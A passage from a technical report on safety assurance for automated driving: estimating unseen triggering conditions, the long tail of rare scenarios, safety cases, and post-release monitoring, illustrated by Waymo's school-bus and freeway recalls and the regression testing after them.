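Suppose a team investigates 1,000 independent cases of unnecessary hard braking and sorts them by triggering condition. Forty conditions appear only once, so the chance that the next case has a new trigger is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If such braking happens once every 5,000 km, the team can expect a new trigger about every 125,000 km. This estimate does not show how dangerous the new triggers will be.

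Estimates of the unseen share can have a large margin of error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error is at worst about 0.61 divided by the number of observations, so with 1,000 observations the typical error can reach 2.5 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. This matters most when the unseen share is tiny, which is what a team hopes to show.

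Counting frames would make the estimate falsely reassuring. Nearly every condition would appear in many frames, so almost none would count as seen only once, and the estimate would drop towards zero.

The result also depends on how finely the team divides conditions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a related measure to motion data from wearable sensors. Dividing 14 activities further by body tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 states from the same data. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. If a team merges all kinds of rain into one condition, its estimate will look better even though the team has learned nothing more about rain.

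The estimate also assumes that future observations come from the same source as the past ones. If the company moves its cars from Phoenix to a snowy city, the 4% no longer applies. Retraining the detector can also invalidate the estimate, even on familiar roads, because the old braking cases show what confused the old model.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, calculate how many samples of driving data it would take to see every scenario type at least once. They include a hypothetical unseen type alongside the known ones. If the unseen type has a probability of 0.1%, they need 2,991 samples for 95% confidence. This nearly matches the 2,995 encounters above because the mathematics is the same, with "the type appears" in place of "the vehicle fails". A type ten times rarer takes about 30,000 samples.

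Three of Hauer and colleagues' four sets of scenarios are fictional, so their study demonstrates a method and does not measure real traffic. They also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains. Their limit also applies to each unseen type separately. A thousand unseen types, each with a probability of one in 100,000, would together make up 1% of all scenarios.

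### Too many rare conditions to find

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, illustrates this problem with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Koopman (2018) then asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
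| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, if every repair works | 1.01 million miles |

A team can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out which world it is in, but not the failure rate before repairs, which is the same in both. The test would produce about 1,000 surprises in either world. In the first, hardly any kind of surprise would appear only once, while in the second about 990 kinds would, giving an estimate of 99%.

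Which world is closer to real traffic is an empirical question, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that rare cases are effectively infinite in number, because ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A stop sign on a fixed pole requires a different response from one held by a construction worker, even if the training data contain plenty of signs, poles and people. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown triggers to reach high confidence may cost more than any company can afford.

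The argument is convincing against a plan to list every condition, but weaker against a plan to repair insufficiencies. Koopman's example assumes that each repair removes only the surprise that prompted it, whereas one repair can cover many conditions. In the sweeper trial, treating every person-sized obstacle as able to move might have prevented six dangerous results, and would probably also help with untested postures.

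### A number or an argument

Some researchers want a numerical target for deciding when a vehicle is safe enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) quotes ISO's requirement that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario be "sufficiently small". Without a number, people can disagree indefinitely about whether it is. Zhao and colleagues point out that testing every class of scenario on a list still leaves the probability of a crash unknown, and argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on the remaining risk. Similarly, draft rules from European regulators, described by de Gelder and Op den Camp in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (2023), would require developers to prove that the remaining risk is lower than that of the existing state of the art.

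Others would rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Koopman (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case. One reason is that a low average crash rate can hide concentrated risk, as when a fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers overall but is unusually dangerous near schools. Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that each software update or change in the environment may invalidate evidence from earlier mileage, and that the human crash rate used for comparison is hard to determine.

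In practice, the two sides differ most over very strict targets. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is no higher than one per 100 million km, a fleet must drive 300 million km without one. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need almost seven years, during which the software would change many times. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone can't demonstrate such low rates, and propose combining it with prior knowledge about the vehicle. Someone then has to justify that knowledge with a structured argument.

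If a safety case has no numbers, the team can describe a careful process and still not know whether the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million. Numerical targets are most useful for errors and conditions that testers can observe hundreds of times. For rarer and more severe harm, the safety case has to rely more on argument, and it should state which numbers come from measurements and which are assumptions.

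Salay and colleagues follow the computer scientist John Rushby in using mathematics to connect the claims and generalising from test results only for the lowest-level claims. Even so, the term for crashes outside their list is difficult to justify. They suggest that it could start from a US classification of crash scenarios that covers all but 0.6% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. This assumes, as they state, that data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated vehicles. The assumption is weak for learned perception, which makes mistakes that people rarely make.

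## Finding new conditions after release

Human crash data are a poor guide to the mistakes of learned perception, but a fleet in service soon produces its own data. In October 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a condition that occurs once every 10,000 km comes up about 320 times a week. If the cars handled all those encounters safely, and somebody would have noticed any failure, one week would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

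Operating the system after release can reveal conditions that nobody listed, replace guesses about exposure with counts, and show whether a repair works outside the test track. In each cycle, engineers detect an event, reconstruct it, name the condition, search past recordings for similar cases, repair the weakness, retest, and watch for recurrence.

### Signals that can start the loop

| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
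|---|---|---|
| Collision | Errors that ended in contact | Dangerous errors that happened to hurt nobody |
| Hard braking | Late reactions and phantom obstacles | Cases where the vehicle should have stopped but drove on smoothly |
| Human takeover | Behaviour that looked wrong to the driver | Anything the driver overlooked; a driverless car has no driver to take over |
| Disagreement between models | Scenes that only one model gets wrong | Mistakes that both models make |
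| Request to remote staff | Scenes the system could not settle by itself | Confident errors, and wrong answers from the staff |
| Public complaint or citation | Visible violations | Events without a witness or a camera |

A confident error that causes no incident may set off none of these. Suppose a car mistakes a stopped school bus for an ordinary bus and passes it without braking. Nobody is hurt, and the car has no reason to ask for help. The error may be discovered only if the bus has a camera. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, where the bus that a Waymo car passed had cameras that film such violations. A school district with these cameras will probably record more violations than one without, even if the cars behave the same way in both. Collisions are much harder to miss. When a Waymo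 car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day.

Teams can find some of the silent errors by having people review a random sample of encounters, whether or not anything seemed to go wrong. They can also estimate how many violations they are missing by comparing two independent sources:

total violations ≈ (found by source A × found by source B) ÷ found by both

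If the company's own monitoring finds 20 violations, bus cameras find 15, and 10 are in both sets, the estimated total is 30. Together the two sources found 25, so both missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both sources tend to find the most blatant cases.

### From one event to a catalogue entry

One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

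Engineers reconstruct an event like this by lining up the camera images with the software's detections, predictions and plans, and looking for the first wrong output. The published account doesn't identify that output. The tracker may have dropped the officer too soon, or the planner may have treated the officer's disappearance as permission to go.

The description of a condition should be specific enough for a tester to reproduce, such as "an officer signals the car to stop, and a passing van then hides the officer for more than two seconds" rather than "police hand signals". Engineers can search old recordings for the same sequence, and they should count the cases where the car behaved correctly as well as the failures. Suppose they find 2,000 encounters in which an officer had stopped the car, and the officer was then hidden in 150 of them. The car moved off too early in six of those 150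 (4%), compared with two of the other 1,850 (0.1%). These counts give the engineers an exposure, meaning how often the condition occurs, and make the obstruction a plausible cause. However, if the search relies on the detector's own labels, it will miss every officer the detector never recognised.

### The school-bus recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its school-bus problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

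| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
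| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo found the September event through its own monitoring. The Atlanta incident in the media report happened on the same day, but the documents do not identify the two as one event. In October, Waymo's engineers found the behaviour while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out. The word "increase" suggests that the cars had also done this before the August release, presumably for other reasons, which the fix may not have addressed.

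The recall report is more useful for identifying the insufficiency than the triggering condition. Waymo wrote that the behaviour occurred "in certain circumstances" but did not describe what in the scene made the software determine that the car was in the way. An outside tester could not reproduce the behaviour from this description.

### Incidents after the fix

The NTSB's preliminary report is the most detailed public account of a later incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for an oncoming school bus on a road in Austin. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car then drove past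 the bus. In total, the Waymo car and five vehicles with human drivers passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This incident shows that asking a person does not guarantee safety, but it does not show why the agent answered wrongly or what the car would have done without an answer. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Press accounts have changed some details. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the car behind the bus. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says the passing vehicles prompted the question, while the NTSB gives only the order of events.

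The catalogue treats remote advice as a component that, like any other, can produce an output insufficiency. Testers should therefore deliberately give the car wrong remote answers and see whether it drives past a school bus's extended stop arm. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria its software or remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed.

NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

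### Judging whether a fix works

If most incidents happen after a fix, the fix did not stop them all, but it may still have had an effect. Suppose there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks between the wide deployment of the August release and the end of the rollout, and 36 in the next 36 school weeks. Two thirds would have happened after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from two to one. These numbers are invented because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the real totals are confidential.

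Even a weekly rate is only a rough guide, since it depends on how many cars are on the road and how often they meet school buses. In its information request, NHTSA therefore asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. If cars had illegally passed one in every 500 stopped school buses before a fix, it would take about 1,500 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

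The best-known count, the 19 violations documented by the Austin school district, is not evidence about the completed fix. The head of NHTSA's defects office had already cited all 19 in an email on 24 November 2025, a week after the rollout ended (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Star reported that, according to the district, five incidents happened in November after a software update, but some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

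Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because citations depend on cameras and police, and the cars met few school buses while US schools were closed for the summer. The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

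While engineers work on a repair, a company can keep its vehicles away from the condition. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pupil pick-up and drop-off times. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported that Waymo restricted its operations the same day one of its cars encountered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. Such restrictions prevent harm, but they also keep the company from seeing whether the repair works on the road.

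Lifting a restriction therefore needs as much care as a new release. Earlier in 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix. But Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo has now stopped freeway driving altogether and is still working on a remedy. The published accounts do not show whether those cars were running the earlier fix, so the new incidents could be due to a failed fix, a missing one or a different triggering condition.

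### A petition about Tesla robotaxis

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition from a member of the public, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A catalogue would list an active school zone as a potential triggering condition. To confirm it, engineers would need the cars' recorded speeds and proof that the lower limit was in force at the time.

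### Retesting after an update

When a team retrains a component, it needs to retest every confirmed entry that depends on that component, and also test everything that uses the component's output, directly or indirectly. In the school-bus recall, Waymo had changed its prediction method, and the unsafe behaviour came from existing features that used the predictions. A team that retested only the changed component against that component's own targets could easily have missed this.

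A fix can also go too far. Waymo's update stops its cars from putting "don't block priority vehicles" ahead of "stay stopped for the school bus". An obvious test is to have a fire engine come up behind a car waiting at a school bus. Another is to have a fire engine come up with no school bus nearby, when the car should still move aside.

Running the whole catalogue after every update may take too long, so teams choose a regression set, a smaller group of tests that each new version must pass:

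| What to include | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Every failure found in service | An old weakness that returns |
| The same scenes without the condition | A fix that makes the vehicle stop or yield needlessly |
| Entries that could lead to severe injury | Rare regressions with the worst results |
| Entries that depend on the changed component or its output | Side effects like the school-bus behaviour |
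| A random sample of ordinary driving | New errors that nobody expected |

Some recordings of each condition should stay out of the training data. Otherwise the new model may pass the test because it has learned those recordings, and still fail the next time a van hides an officer.

Teams should compare the old and new versions case by case, because a lower failure count can hide new failures. If the old version fails 20 of 1,000 recorded scenes and the new one fails 12, the new version may have fixed 11 failures, kept nine and added three. If the 11 fixed failures were needless braking and the three new ones all involve pedestrians, the update has probably made the vehicle more dangerous.

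One run per scene is rarely enough. If an update makes a vehicle fail in 10% of encounters with a condition, testers need 29 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But with 400 entries and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 20 would appear to get worse even if nothing had changed, so testers should repeat the tests for those entries before rejecting the update.

A gradual rollout provides another check on a fix. From 5 to 17 November 2025, only some of Waymo's cars had the fix. Comparing cars with and without it in the same city on the same days is fairer than comparing September with January, because both groups meet similar buses, traffic and weather. This requires recording the software version for every encounter, including those in which nothing went wrong.
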